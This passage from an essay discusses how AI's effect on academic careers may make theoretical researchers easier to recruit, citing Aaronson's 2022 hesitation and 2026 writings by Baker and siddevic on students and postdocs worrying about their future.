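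Experienced theorists may also be easier to persuade now than in 2022, when Aaronson hesitated and his own subject still looked secure. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, writes that students and researchers without permanent posts are "understandably – freaking out" about their future. In *Some thoughts on theoretical research in 2026*, siddevic describes deciding against a postdoc in theoretical computer science partly because AI was making academic papers worth less. A patron can now offer theorists less to make up for what they would leave behind, but so can the AI companies, which need mathematicians for their own research.
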